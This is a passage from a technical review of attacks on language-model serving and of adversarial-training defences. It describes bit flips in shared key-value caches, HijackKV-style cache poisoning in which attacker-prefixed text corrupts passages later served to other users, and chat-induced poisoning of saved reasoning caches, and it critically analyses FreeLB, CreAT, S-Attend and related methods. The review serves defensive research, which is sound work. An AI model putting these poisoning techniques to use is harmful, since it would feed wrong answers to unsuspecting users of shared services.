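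The attacker still needs a way to flip the bit. Rowhammer, a hardware attack, does this by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows of a memory chip. Al Nahian and colleagues report physically flipping a chosen cache bit on an Nvidia A6000 graphics card. Error-correcting memory is the main defence, but they note that operators don't always switch it on because it can slow machine-learning work by 3% to 10%. They also note that some Rowhammer attacks have bypassed it.

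Smaller changes to values do much less damage. Yamamoto and Matsuura studied bit flips in vLLM, widely used software for running language models. When many requests share an opening text, vLLM keeps one copy of that text's keys and values. They simulated the flips in software and say that physically hitting a particular shared block has not been demonstrated. In Qwen3-8B, flips at 13 of the 16 bit positions in a value almost always left the output coherent, though often different. The change persisted for every later request that read the block.

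A different answer can still be correct, so in a follow-up, *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), Yamamoto and Matsuura counted how many correct answers became wrong. The table shows the results of a flip that changes one stored number by between a quarter and a half.

| Task | Correct answers that changed, % | Correct answers that became wrong, % | Harmful share of changes, % |
|---|---|---|---|
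| MBPP+ (programming) | 13 | 0.29 | 2.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 64 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.53 | 0.31 | 59 |

Most changes on TriviaQA did harm, but there were very few of them. To find out which questions were at risk, Yamamoto and Matsuura had the unaltered model answer each one 16 times with random sampling. All the harm on TriviaQA occurred on the 11% of questions that the model sometimes got wrong. On MMLU-Pro, such questions made up half the total and accounted for 95% of the harm.

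This fits the low-confidence explanation of HackAttend's results on multiple-choice tasks. A modest internal disturbance mainly changes answers that were already unreliable. Changing how the server grouped requests made 1.5% of the MMLU-Pro answers wrong even without a flip.

Because the corrupted answers look like ordinary mistakes, Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the cache rather than the output. They propose storing a checksum, a short number computed from a block's contents, and checking it against the block before each batch of requests. Any single flipped bit would change the checksum, so the damage would end after one batch.

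### Poisoning a cache without writing to it

An attacker may not need access to the cache if the service reuses one user's stored keys and values for another user. A passage's keys and values depend on the text before it, so some services reuse them only when all the preceding text also matches. The model would have computed the same numbers in that case anyway. Newer systems save more time by reusing a passage's keys and values wherever the passage appears, even after different text.

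*HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) exploits this shortcut. The attacker submits a request that places specially chosen text before a passage other people are likely to use, such as a company's list of common questions. When another user's request contains that passage, the service may supply the stored version, which is still influenced by the attacker's text even though the victim's request contains none of it.

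Zhang and colleagues found that changing the preceding text typically altered a passage's keys by about 50% and its values by about 25%. The attack therefore changes both the attention scores and the content that attention retrieves. They didn't test the two effects separately. Reusing only the poisoned keys, and then only the poisoned values, would show which of them leads to the false answer.

When the attacker had a local copy of the target model to compute gradients, the attack produced the chosen wrong answer 94% of the time on average. On the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, optimised text succeeded 100% of the time, plain misinformation 23.5%, and random text of the same length as the optimised text 0%.

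The attack succeeded much less often when the attacker had no copy of the target model. Text optimised on Llama-3.1-8B produced the attacker's chosen answer in about 37% of attempts on models of similar or larger size, and about 13% on two smaller ones. It changed the answer in some way far more often, but reusing cached passages may account for some of those changes. Even without an attack, reusing them after different text cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 73% to 58%.

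Recomputing part of the reused passage in its new context weakens the attack but reduces the time saved. When the service recomputed half of the passage, the attack still succeeded 39% of the time on average. Recomputing 80% lowered this to about 12%.

These figures assume that the attacker's version is already in the cache. In practice, a popular passage may already have a clean entry, and an obscure one may never appear in another user's request. Zhang and colleagues consider reuse safe when all the preceding text matches. Such reuse is safe from this attack, but Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped bits in copies shared under that same condition.

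The attack in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) uses no gradients. It targets a system that saves the keys and values of its past answers to help with similar questions, but discards the reasoning that came before each answer. Through ordinary chat, an attacker leads the model to produce misleading reasoning and then a harmless-looking answer, whose keys and values the system saves.

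To isolate the effect of the discarded reasoning, Zhu and colleagues processed the same saved answer with and without it. The attack succeeded more often with the reasoning for all three models on all three datasets. The saved words were identical, so the difference must have come from the keys and values.

When the later question was the same as the attacker's, the attack succeeded 40% to 79% of the time. Its success rate was higher than HijackKV's in eight of the nine combinations, though HijackKV, which ranged from 2% to 68%, was tested with only a limited search for its text. When the system retrieved saved answers for related questions, success fell to between 16% and 46%. Even these rates are higher than an attacker should expect in practice, because the store seems to have held only poisoned entries, whereas a real one would also contain many clean ones. The rates on GPQA, a set of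 four-option science questions, were 20% to 24%, about what random guessing would give for any particular wrong option. The results on two programming datasets, 16% to 46%, are better evidence that the attack works, because a model is unlikely to write the attacker's chosen fault into a program by chance.

A detector that checked the saved answers flagged only 1% of them. Zhu and colleagues suggest also checking the prompt and the discarded reasoning before storing anything, though this adds moderation work.

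## Adversarial training on embeddings and on attention

Besides limiting what an attacker can reach, developers can train a model to give the right answer despite small perturbations. They usually do this with adversarial training, in which they search for a harmful perturbation of each training example and then train the model on the perturbed version. With text, most researchers perturb the embeddings and a few perturb attention. In several of their experiments, random perturbations gave much of the benefit of worst-case ones.

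### Why text models perturb embeddings

Let X be the embeddings of a text, y its correct label, and L the loss of a model f with parameters θ. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss when every example receives its worst perturbation δ, up to a size limit ε:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

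The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Neither has an exact solution for a neural network, so the training program approximates the attack with projected gradient ascent. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, moves δ a fixed distance along it, and scales δ back to length ε if it is longer than that. After several such steps, the program updates the model's parameters to lower the loss at X + δ.

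These steps need small changes. Words are discrete and can't change slightly, but an embedding can move a short distance in any direction. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) also point out that replacing a word can change the correct label, as it can with TextFooler. They assume that a small enough change to the embeddings preserves the label.

They also call an attacker who perturbs embeddings strictly stronger than one who replaces words, because embeddings can move to points that match no word. But this is true only if ε is large enough to cover the word replacements. In one of their tests, ε was 1% of the length of the whole embedding matrix. For a text of 25 tokens with equally long vectors, that is 5% of the length of one token's vector. An attacker who applied the whole perturbation to one token could reach another word only if the two vectors had a cosine similarity of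 at least 0.998, and even near-synonyms are rarely that close. A model could therefore withstand every permitted change to its embeddings and still fail when TextFooler replaces a word.

### FreeLB: training on every step of the attack

Every ascent step takes a forward and a backward pass, so an attack with many steps makes training several times slower. Standard adversarial training updates the model using only the final perturbation. But the backward pass that computes the gradient for δ can also compute the gradient for the parameters with almost no extra computation, and FreeLB uses both.

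1. Start from a small random perturbation.
2. Compute the loss, store the gradient for the parameters, and move the perturbation one step towards higher loss.
3. Do this K times, averaging the stored gradients.
4. Update the parameters once with the average.

FreeLB in effect trains on K perturbed copies of each example. The first copy has only random noise, because FreeLB stores its gradient before updating the perturbation. With K = 2, half of the training signal therefore comes from random noise and half from a perturbation that has been updated once.

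Dropout switches off a random part of the network on each pass, so each step of the attack would target a slightly different model. FreeLB avoids this by keeping the same parts switched off for all K steps. On RTE, a small inference dataset, RoBERTa-large had a median accuracy of 85.6% with ordinary training, 87.1% with FreeLB when dropout changed between steps, and 88.1% with FreeLB when dropout stayed fixed.

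Zhu and colleagues wanted FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary text and say they were not studying security. It raised BERT-base's overall score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. Accuracy on SST-2, one of the nine, hardly changed (93.5% to 93.6%). With images, by contrast, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

The FreeLB paper measured one kind of robustness, using a 2,000-step search for the perturbation that raised the loss most. On the paraphrase dataset MRPC, the median rise was 0.0102 after ordinary training, 0.0057 after standard adversarial training and 0.0036 after FreeLB. On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, the median rise after standard adversarial training was about 0.013, roughly 20 times the rise after ordinary training. The rise after FreeLB was about three quarters smaller than after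 ordinary training. FreeLB thus made the model less sensitive to the kind of perturbation it had trained on, but the test did not change any words.

### Adding pre-made examples to the training data

Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, distinguish methods that put perturbations into the training loss from adversarial data augmentation. In augmentation, a developer runs an attack such as TextFooler and adds the altered texts, with their original labels, to the training data. Liong and colleagues use augmentation as one of the baselines for their own defence, S-Attend.

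| | Data augmentation | FreeLB | CreAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Words | Embeddings | Embeddings |
| When the attack runs | Usually once, before training | At every training step | At every training step |
| Aim of the attack | A wrong prediction | A higher loss | A higher loss and a changed encoder output |
| What the model trains on | Original and altered texts | Every step of the attack | The original and the last step |

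Augmented texts contain real word changes, which are much larger than the limit ε usually allows. However, a fixed set of these texts targets the weaknesses of the model the developer attacked, and the new model may develop others as it trains. FreeLB and CreAT instead attack the current model throughout training. Augmentation also carries the attack's errors into the training data. For example, if a substitution reversed the meaning of a review, the model learns from a wrong label.

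The division is not always clean. Goyal and colleagues list several methods that perturb embeddings under data augmentation.

### CreAT and the uneven benefits of adversarial training

In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base in several ways. Standard adversarial training raised accuracy by 0.9 points on MNLI and 1.2 on SST-2, but lowered it by 3.4 on HellaSwag. The table gives accuracy in percent. In AlphaNLI, the model picks the more likely explanation of two events, and RACE consists of reading-comprehension questions from exams.

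| Training | MNLI | DREAM | HellaSwag | AlphaNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 63.0 | 39.4 | 65.2 | 65.3 |
| Standard adversarial | 85.2 | 63.8 | 36.0 | 64.9 | 63.0 |
| FreeLB | 85.5 | 64.1 | 39.8 | 65.3 | 62.8 |
| CreAT | 85.3 | 66.0 | 40.5 | 67.0 | 68.0 |

FreeLB slightly lowered the average score over the last four of these tasks and a name-finding task, from 56.3 to 56.0. They report a rise to 56.4, but that doesn't match the average of FreeLB's five scores.

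The attack's step size may explain part of the drop in score on HellaSwag. FreeLB scored 36.6% with a step of 0.1 and 39.8% with a step of 0.001. The limit ε was 0.1 and the attack took at most two steps, so in the better-scoring setting it moved the perturbation no more than a fiftieth of the permitted distance from its random start.

Wu, Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation. A fine-tuned BERT has an encoder (the transformer layers) that turns text into vectors and a small classifier that turns those vectors into an answer. On MNLI and SST-2, the standard attack raised the loss and considerably changed the encoder's output. On HellaSwag, it raised the loss but changed the encoder's output no more than random noise did. They infer that the attack mainly fooled the classifier, so the encoder learned little from it.

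CreAT, short for contextualized representation-adversarial training, therefore gives the attack a second aim. If h(X) is the encoder's output, the attack looks for the perturbation

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; L(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y)\;-\;\tau\,\cos\big(h(X),\,h(X+\delta)\big)$$

The second term rewards perturbations that make the encoder's output less similar to the original, and τ sets its weight. Setting τ to zero gives standard adversarial training. The model then trains on the original and the perturbed example with equal weight.

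Wu, Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps only if it makes the encoder's output more robust. Their ablation results on MNLI count against this. When they removed the first term, so that the attack only tried to change the encoder's output, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 65.0% on DREAM but fell from 84.3% to 83.5% on MNLI. Adding random noise to the embeddings gave 63.6% on DREAM, which was more than half of the gain from standard adversarial training, which reached 64.0% in the same experiment. Noise gave no gain on MNLI, so the direction of the perturbation mattered there.

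CreAT was also tested on *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark made by applying 14 text attacks to GLUE tasks and having people check the results. BERT-base averaged 35.4% on the development set, and 37.6% when fine-tuned with FreeLB. With 100,000 steps of further pre-training using CreAT, followed by the usual fine-tuning, it averaged 39.1%. The same further pre-training without CreAT gave 36.4%, so CreAT itself added 2.7 points. FreeLB's result is not directly comparable because it involved no further pre-training.

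Pre-training with CreAT raised the average score of the much stronger DeBERTa-large on the benchmark's test set from 59.1% to 61.1%. The gain was again uneven, with accuracy rising from 57.9% to 63.5% on SST-2 but falling from 78.9% to 72.0% on RTE. On HellaSwag, CreAT raised DeBERTa-large's score from 93.0% to 94.9%.

### Perturbing the attention scores of recurrent models

Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, moved the perturbation from the embeddings to the attention scores, in response to Jain and Wallace's finding that attention weights are unreliable explanations. They used the same kind of recurrent model. It reads the text in both directions, gives each word one attention score, applies a softmax, and classifies the weighted average of the words' vectors. If s is the list of scores, the perturbation is a single step of length ε along the gradient:

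$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},\qquad g=\nabla_{s}\,L$$

In what Kitada and Iyatomi call Attention AT, the model trains on the sum of two losses, one computed with the scores s and the other with the perturbed scores s + r. The gradient g is the mask gradient derived earlier. Its entries sum to zero, so the perturbation r lowers some scores by the same total amount as it raises others. Unlike HackAttend, Attention AT does not mask any attention links.

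A second version, Attention iAT, is meant to make attention easier to interpret. It builds each word's perturbation from the differences between that word's attention score and every other word's, scaled to a fixed length. This produces a useful perturbation even when the model attends to all the words almost equally.

The table shows results on four of their ten datasets. SST and IMDB are film reviews, and bAbI task 2 asks questions about short stories that require combining two facts. The figures are F1 scores in percent, except for bAbI, where they are accuracies.

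| Training | SST | IMDB | bAbI task 2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 88.8 | 45.1 | 78.6 |
| Adversarial, on embeddings | 79.6 | 89.7 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| Random noise in attention scores | 81.9 | 89.8 | 80.6 | 79.2 |
| Attention AT | 81.7 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 79.2 |
| Attention iAT | 82.2 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 79.3 |

Most of the improvement came from perturbing the scores at all. On nine of the ten datasets, random noise gave between 66% and 90% of the gain from Attention iAT. (On the tenth, ordinary training already reached 99.9%.)

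The direction of the perturbation mattered more for interpretation. Kitada and Iyatomi measured the correlation between the attention weights and a gradient-based estimate of each word's importance. On IMDB, it was 0.79 after ordinary training, 0.63 with random noise and 0.86 with Attention iAT. Random noise also lowered the correlation on most of the other datasets.

Kitada and Iyatomi also cite the method's tolerance of large perturbations as an advantage. When they raised ε to 30, its performance hardly changed, while that of adversarial training on embeddings got worse. But a perturbation of length 30, spread over an 18-word review, typically shifts each attention score by about 7. Shifting one score by 7 while another stays the same changes the ratio of their attention weights by a factor of more than a thousand. A model that learns to classify reviews despite such changes may have learned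 to do without attention, which is easier for a recurrent network than for BERT. Kitada and Iyatomi left BERT to future work and measured performance on ordinary test data, without attacking the trained models.

Kitada and Iyatomi's sequel, *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2021), removed the need for labels. The attack looks for the perturbation that most increases the KL divergence between the model's perturbed and unperturbed predictions, so training can also use unlabelled text. With 50,000 unlabelled sentences, this training raised the F1 score on SST from 81.7 to 83.2, while perturbing embeddings with the same text gave 83.0. The extra text therefore reduced the advantage of attention over embeddings on that dataset from two points to 0.2.

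### Adversarial Self-Attention: learning the worst mask

Adversarial Self-Attention, the method of Wu, Ding and colleagues that inspired HackAttend, applies the same idea to BERT. It blocks attention units completely instead of adding small numbers to the scores. It also trains a mask generator along with the model, because searching for a new mask for every text, as HackAttend does, would be slow during training.

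The generator adds two learned matrices to each layer. They produce a second set of queries and keys from the layer's input, and the dot products of these decide which units to block. A yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient, so the generator uses a standard approximation that lets gradients pass through it. Let p be the model's prediction for a text x, μ the mask, and η the generator's parameters. Training then solves

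$$\min_\theta\,\max_\eta\;\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + D\big(p_\theta(x),\,p_\theta(x,\mu_\eta)\big) - \tau\,\lVert\mu_\eta\rVert$$

Here D is the KL divergence between the predictions without and with the mask, and ‖μ‖ is the number of blocked units. The model learns to answer correctly and to keep its answer when the mask is applied, while the generator learns to change that answer by blocking as few units as possible. Without the penalty, it could block nearly everything. (Wu, Ding and colleagues print the penalty with a plus sign, but they also explain that a smaller τ leads to more blocking, which requires a minus.)

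Adversarial training normally alternates between updating the attack and updating the model, with a backward pass for each. Gradient reversal computes the gradients for both in a single backward pass, using a layer that flips the sign of those that reach the generator. The same update then trains the model to lower the divergence and the generator to raise it.

In timings by Wu, Ding and colleagues, this method took about twice as long as ordinary training on sequences of 512 tokens, although they introduce it as having no training overhead. It was slightly faster than FreeLB with two steps. FreeLB with three steps and SMART, a similar method, took three to four times as long as ordinary training.

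The learned masks raised BERT-base's average score on seven datasets from 76.4 to 77.6, including a rise from 93.2% to 94.1% on SST-2.

### Learned masks against random ones

Wu, Ding and colleagues also replaced the generator with three simpler rules, keeping the rest of the training objective. The first blocks units at random with a fixed probability of 5% or 10%, whichever worked better. The second also blocks units at random, but at the generator's masking rate for each training step. The third always blocks the units with the largest attention weights.

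They compared the rules on three tasks. PAWS-QQP involves judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The questions share most of their words but in a different order, so matching words works poorly. WNUT-17 involves finding rare names in text. The table gives accuracy, or F1 for WNUT-17, averaged over five runs, with the reported spread.

| Training | PAWS-QQP | HellaSwag | WNUT-17 |
|---|---|---|---|
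| Ordinary | 81.7 ± 1.2 | 39.7 ± 0.3 | 47.8 ± 1.1 |
| Random masks, fixed rate | 86.1 ± 1.2 | 40.5 ± 0.2 | 48.2 ± 1.0 |
| Random masks, copied rate | 85.4 ± 1.5 | 40.2 ± 0.2 | 48.7 ± 0.9 |
| Largest weights masked | 84.6 ± 0.9 | 39.9 ± 0.3 | 47.3 ± 1.1 |
| Learned masks | 87.7 ± 1.5 | 40.8 ± 0.3 | 49.8 ± 0.7 |
| FreeLB | 86.3 ± 1.3 | 39.6 ± 0.4 | – |

Random masks at a fixed rate achieved 73% of the learned masks' gain on both PAWS-QQP and HellaSwag. They matched FreeLB on PAWS-QQP and beat it on HellaSwag, without any search for a harmful perturbation. The learned masks beat random masks by only 1.6 points on PAWS-QQP and 0.3 on HellaSwag, though Wu, Ding and colleagues describe them as better by a large margin. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, each difference is about 1.9 times its standard error, so chance could plausibly account for both.

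WNUT-17 is the exception: random masks at a fixed rate gave only a fifth of the gain there, and the difference from learned masks is almost three times its standard error. Perhaps it matters more which links the model learns to do without when it has to label every word, as it does in this task, but this is a guess based on only one such dataset.

Copying the generator's masking rate didn't help on PAWS-QQP or HellaSwag, so any advantage of the learned masks there comes from which units they block, not how many. Masking the largest weights was the worst of the three rules on every task, and on WNUT-17 it was worse than ordinary training. This fits HackAttend's results on ReClor, where ranking by weight was less efficient than ranking by gradient.

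All three rules kept the term that penalises changes in prediction under the mask, so some of the gain credited to random masking may come from this term.

### Attention maps and live attacks

Training on perturbed embeddings may offer little protection for attention. Wu, Ding and colleagues found that the perturbations of FreeLB and SMART hardly changed BERT's attention maps, so the model kept attending to the same words. Wu, Liu and colleagues found that standard adversarial training disturbed attention only weakly, and that CreAT disturbed it more. Training on perturbed embeddings therefore rarely exposes a model to disrupted attention, which may be why HackAttend with a 1% budget still overturned every correct ReClor answer from models trained with FreeLB and with CreAT.

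The benchmark gains don't measure resistance to an attacker either. Adversarial GLUE, PAWS-QQP and HellaSwag are static test sets, and their creators chose the difficult examples before anyone trained these models. A model can do better on them by avoiding the mistakes of earlier models or by getting better at the task. The PAWS-QQP gain is especially close to ordinary learning, because Wu, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on training pairs from the same dataset.

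The natural test for Adversarial Self-Attention would be to run HackAttend on the trained model. During training, the generator produces each mask in one pass from patterns it learned over the whole training set. A gradient search against the trained model on a single text could well find harmful masks that the generator never produced.

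## Attention smoothing as a defence

In Wu and colleagues' experiments with Adversarial Self-Attention, random masks gave much of the benefit of learned ones, so a developer might skip the search for harmful masks altogether. Attention smoothing does this. It spreads a model's attention over more tokens, or masks attention at random during training, so that the model relies less on a few attention units. Liong and colleagues call their version S-Attend, and report that it protects against word-level attacks about as well as adversarial training does. (Hossain and colleagues' cache defence, which averages attention over successive steps, smooths attention while the model runs and leaves training alone.)

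### How S-Attend works

During fine-tuning, S-Attend masks each attention unit in every head with a fixed probability. Liong and colleagues tried masking rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The model otherwise trains as usual, with no gradient ranking and no extra passes through the network. For a text of 128 tokens, a rate of 0.1 masks about 1,600 units per head and 236,000 across BERT-base's 144 heads.

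Liong and colleagues chose random masks because storing adversarial ones for many heads and layers would slow training or take up a lot of space. A complete set of masks for one 128-token text has nearly 2.4 million entries, or about 0.3 megabytes at one bit each. But HackAttend blocks so few units that a list of their positions would be much smaller, and Adversarial Self-Attention generates its masks during training and stores none. A better reason to use random masks is that they avoid the computation needed to search for adversarial ones.

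Training with random masks rarely exposes a language model to the most harmful failure of a single head. In the earlier simple model, the effects of blocking single units follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s and add up. Masking a random half of a 10,000-unit head typically shifts the loss by about 50s in either direction, while blocking the most harmful 1% of its units raises the loss by 267s. If all 144 heads are alike, masking a random half of the units in every head brings the typical shift to about 600s. S-Attend can therefore disturb the language model as much as HackAttend does, but it spreads the disturbance over the whole network and helps the right answer as often as it hurts it.

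Liong and colleagues argue that S-Attend should help because random masking activates more of the model's components, which makes the model less sensitive to noisy input. They also argue that masking leads the model to learn more general representations that capture the meaning of the whole text. For this second reason they cite *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), but that paper studies worst-case perturbations of a network's parameters, so it gives little support for random masks on attention.

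Smoothing may limit the effect of a replaced word because a head's output is a sum of value vectors weighted by attention. If an attacker replaces one word and the attention weights stay the same, the change in the head's output for a token is proportional to that token's attention weight on the replaced word. Lowering the weight from 0.6 to 0.2 cuts the effect to a third. However, this also weakens the word's influence in unaltered texts, which can hurt accuracy when one word decides the answer. An attacker can also recover some of the lost effect by replacing several words.

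### The "solid" example

Liong and colleagues illustrate S-Attend with the earlier review "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis", in which BERT-Attack replaced "solid" with "hard". Unlike the ordinary model, the S-Attend model still classified the altered review as positive. In the fourth head of layer 10, the ordinary model attended mainly to "solid" and "examination", while the S-Attend model attended to "midlife" and "crisis". Liong and colleagues conclude that S-Attend had learned to focus on critical cues when a substituted word might mislead it.

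"Midlife" and "crisis" describe the film's subject, though, and neither is praise, so more attention to them doesn't explain a positive prediction. One head out of 144 may also have had little influence on that prediction. The altered review may no longer be positive, so an unchanged answer may come from a better reading of the sentence or from too little attention to the changed word. BERT-Attack chose "hard" to fool the ordinary model, so the example doesn't show whether another substitute would fool the S-Attend model.

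A better demonstration would include both substitutions that preserve the meaning and substitutions that reverse it, such as replacing "solid" with "shallow". A robust model should change its answer only when the meaning is reversed.

### The attention dropout already in BERT

BERT's standard training already includes attention dropout, which sets randomly chosen attention weights to zero. In the Hugging Face library's version of BERT, dropout zeroes each weight with a default probability of 0.1 and divides the surviving weights by 0.9, so that each weight's expected value stays the same.

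Attention dropout works after the softmax, whereas HackAttend's mask works before it. The table compares the two, along with the related methods DropAttention and AttentionDrop, for a row with scores of 2, 1 and 0 when each method selects the first token.

| Method | Weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1 |
| Attention dropout at 0.1 | 0, 0.27, 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Mask before the softmax | 0, 0.73, 0.27 | 1 |
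| DropAttention | 0, 0.73, 0.27 | 1 |
| AttentionDrop, hard masking | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 1 |

Only masks that let the other tokens take over the missing weight give a model practice with the kind of disturbance that HackAttend causes.

It isn't clear whether S-Attend masks before or after the softmax. Liong and colleagues write in one place that it smooths "attention scores" and in another that it masks "attention weights", and they never say where they apply the mask. They may well apply it at the same point as in HackAttend. The line of their training code that applies the mask would settle the question.

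If S-Attend masks after the softmax, it is close to raising the attention dropout rate. Liong and colleagues don't mention dropout in their list of fine-tuning settings, so they may have kept BERT's default rate of 10%. Masking rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 would then raise the share of dropped weights to 19%, 28% and 55%. Liong and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to fine-tune BERT with ordinary attention dropout at these higher rates. Even a real improvement from S-Attend might therefore come from an increase in dropout that BERT's existing settings already allow.

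### DropAttention

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *DropAttention*, had already compared the two kinds of dropping. Their method sets random attention weights to zero and then divides each row by its new total. Let a be the attention weights, s the scores, and m a random mask with 0 for a dropped unit and 1 for a kept one. The new weight on token j is

$$\frac{m_j a_j}{\sum_i m_i a_i}=\frac{m_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_i m_i e^{s_i}}$$

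Masking the same units before the softmax also gives the right-hand side, so it is equivalent to dropping them and renormalising. If S-Attend masks before the softmax, it is the simplest form of DropAttention, applied to fine-tuning BERT.

Renormalising also changes what the model learns to avoid. Let p be the masking rate, v the value of each token (a single number, for simplicity) and o the row's output without masking. The variance that random masking adds to the output is

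$$\text{dropout: } \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j a_j^2 v_j^2 \qquad\quad \text{renormalised: } \approx \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j a_j^2 (v_j-o)^2$$

The approximation holds when no single weight is large. Noise in the output usually raises the training loss, so the model learns to reduce it. Both sums contain squared weights, so the model can reduce the noise by spreading attention over more tokens. Ordinary dropout adds noise even when all the tokens have the same value and dropping one loses no information, but renormalising removes the noise in that case.

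Lin and colleagues' results favour renormalising. They trained transformers on six text-classification datasets, and accuracy averaged 81.4% without DropAttention. Dropping whole tokens from a head's attention raised the average to 82.9% with renormalising, but only to 81.5% with dropout's usual scaling. Dropping single units, as S-Attend does, gave 82.2% with renormalising and 81.5% with the usual scaling. They reported the best settings for each dataset and used the same settings for both kinds of scaling, which may have favoured the renormalised version if they tuned for it. Their models were also weaker than a fine-tuned BERT. On the film-review dataset MR, their model without DropAttention scored 76.9%, while BERT reached 86.0% in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

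DropAttention can also drop runs of neighbouring tokens. Lin and colleagues added this because a model that loses one word can often recover related information from the surrounding words in the next layer. To drop a share p of the units in runs of length w, DropAttention picks starting points at a rate of p/w. Most of their best settings for classifying text used runs of two or three tokens. S-Attend masks units independently, so it leaves the model more ways to recover information from surrounding words.

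Lin and colleagues measured the smoothing itself, which Liong and colleagues did not do for S-Attend. They used entropy, which is zero when one token has all the attention and largest when all tokens have equal shares:

$$H=-\sum_j a_j\log a_j$$

Entropy rose with the drop rate and the length of the runs, and the largest weight in each row tended to shrink. The heads also became more alike, which Lin and colleagues argue makes a model more robust because it no longer depends on one head. But they ran no adversarial attacks, and similar heads may all fail on the same altered text.

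### AttentionDrop

In *AttentionDrop*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2025) propose three ways to disturb attention during training. They call these the first regularizers to act directly on attention, though DropAttention did so six years earlier.

**Hard masking** selects the largest scores in each row (the top 3, 5 or 10) and sets each one to zero with a probability of 5% to 20%. Most of S-Attend's masks fall on units with tiny weights, whereas hard masking targets the strongest links. A link with a score of zero can still receive attention, as in the table above, where the first token keeps 21%.

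The effect of setting a score to zero also depends on the overall level of the scores in its row, which shouldn't matter. Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same weights as 12, 11 and 10, or −1, −2 and −3. Setting the largest score to zero cuts that token's weight from 0.67 to 0.21 in the first row and almost to zero in the second, but raises it to 0.84 in the third. Replacing the score with minus infinity would reduce the weight to zero in all three.

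**Blurring** mixes each score with its neighbours, using bell-shaped weights that span five positions. At the strongest setting, a score keeps about 79% of its value and receives about 11% of each adjacent score. In a row with scores of 0, 4 and 0, this lowers the middle token's attention weight from 0.96 to 0.88. Blurring relies on neighbouring positions being related, which is a reasonable assumption for parts of an image but less so for words, where "not" and the word after it may need very different amounts of attention.

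**Consistency training** runs the model twice on each input with different random disturbances. If P₁ and P₂ are the two predictions, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P_1\,\|\,P_2)$$

The second term penalises the model when its predictions disagree, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Adversarial Self-Attention has a similar term, but it compares a masked prediction with an unmasked one. The second run lowers training speed from 320 images per second to 160, while hard masking alone lowers it only to 310.

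Baig and colleagues tested robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with an attack that uses gradients to change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range.

| Training | Clean accuracy, % | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 93.5 | 43.1 |
| R-Drop | 94.1 | 45.7 |
| Hard masking | 94.5 | 47.2 |
| With consistency training | 94.8 | 48.2 |

R-Drop applies a consistency penalty to ordinary dropout. It achieved about half of the total gain in robust accuracy, so much of the benefit may come from making predictions consistent, regardless of the type of disturbance used.

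These figures are weak evidence about attacks on text, and they are doubtful even for images. In *ProTransformer*, Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of attack with the same pixel limit on an ordinary vision transformer, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.7% to 0.3%. Baig and colleagues' dropout model kept 43.1%, so either Baig and colleagues used a much weaker attack or their training differed in a way they don't describe. A weak attack may miss mistakes that a stronger one would find, and a lead of four or five points might then disappear.

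Their description of the model is also puzzling. They name ViT-B/16, which divides an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and give the image size as 32 by 32. That makes four squares and a classification token, so each row has five scores. Selecting the top five would select the whole row, and selecting the top ten would be impossible.

Their theory doesn't fill the gap either. They bound how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, using a term for the KL divergence between noisy and exact scores. That divergence is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. Their calculation gives a finite value only because it drops the infinite part.

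### Randomized smoothing and label smoothing

Label smoothing, another defence with a similar name, changes the answers that a model trains on. On a four-option question, the target probability might be 0.925 instead of 1 for the right option, and 0.025 instead of 0 for each wrong option. This discourages extreme confidence but doesn't directly alter attention.

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input or to a model's internal vectors, runs the model many times, and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, no change to the input shorter than R can alter the result:

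$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a certified radius of 1.28σ, while 0.6 and 0.4 give only 0.25σ. S-Attend runs the finished model once without masks and has no such guarantee.

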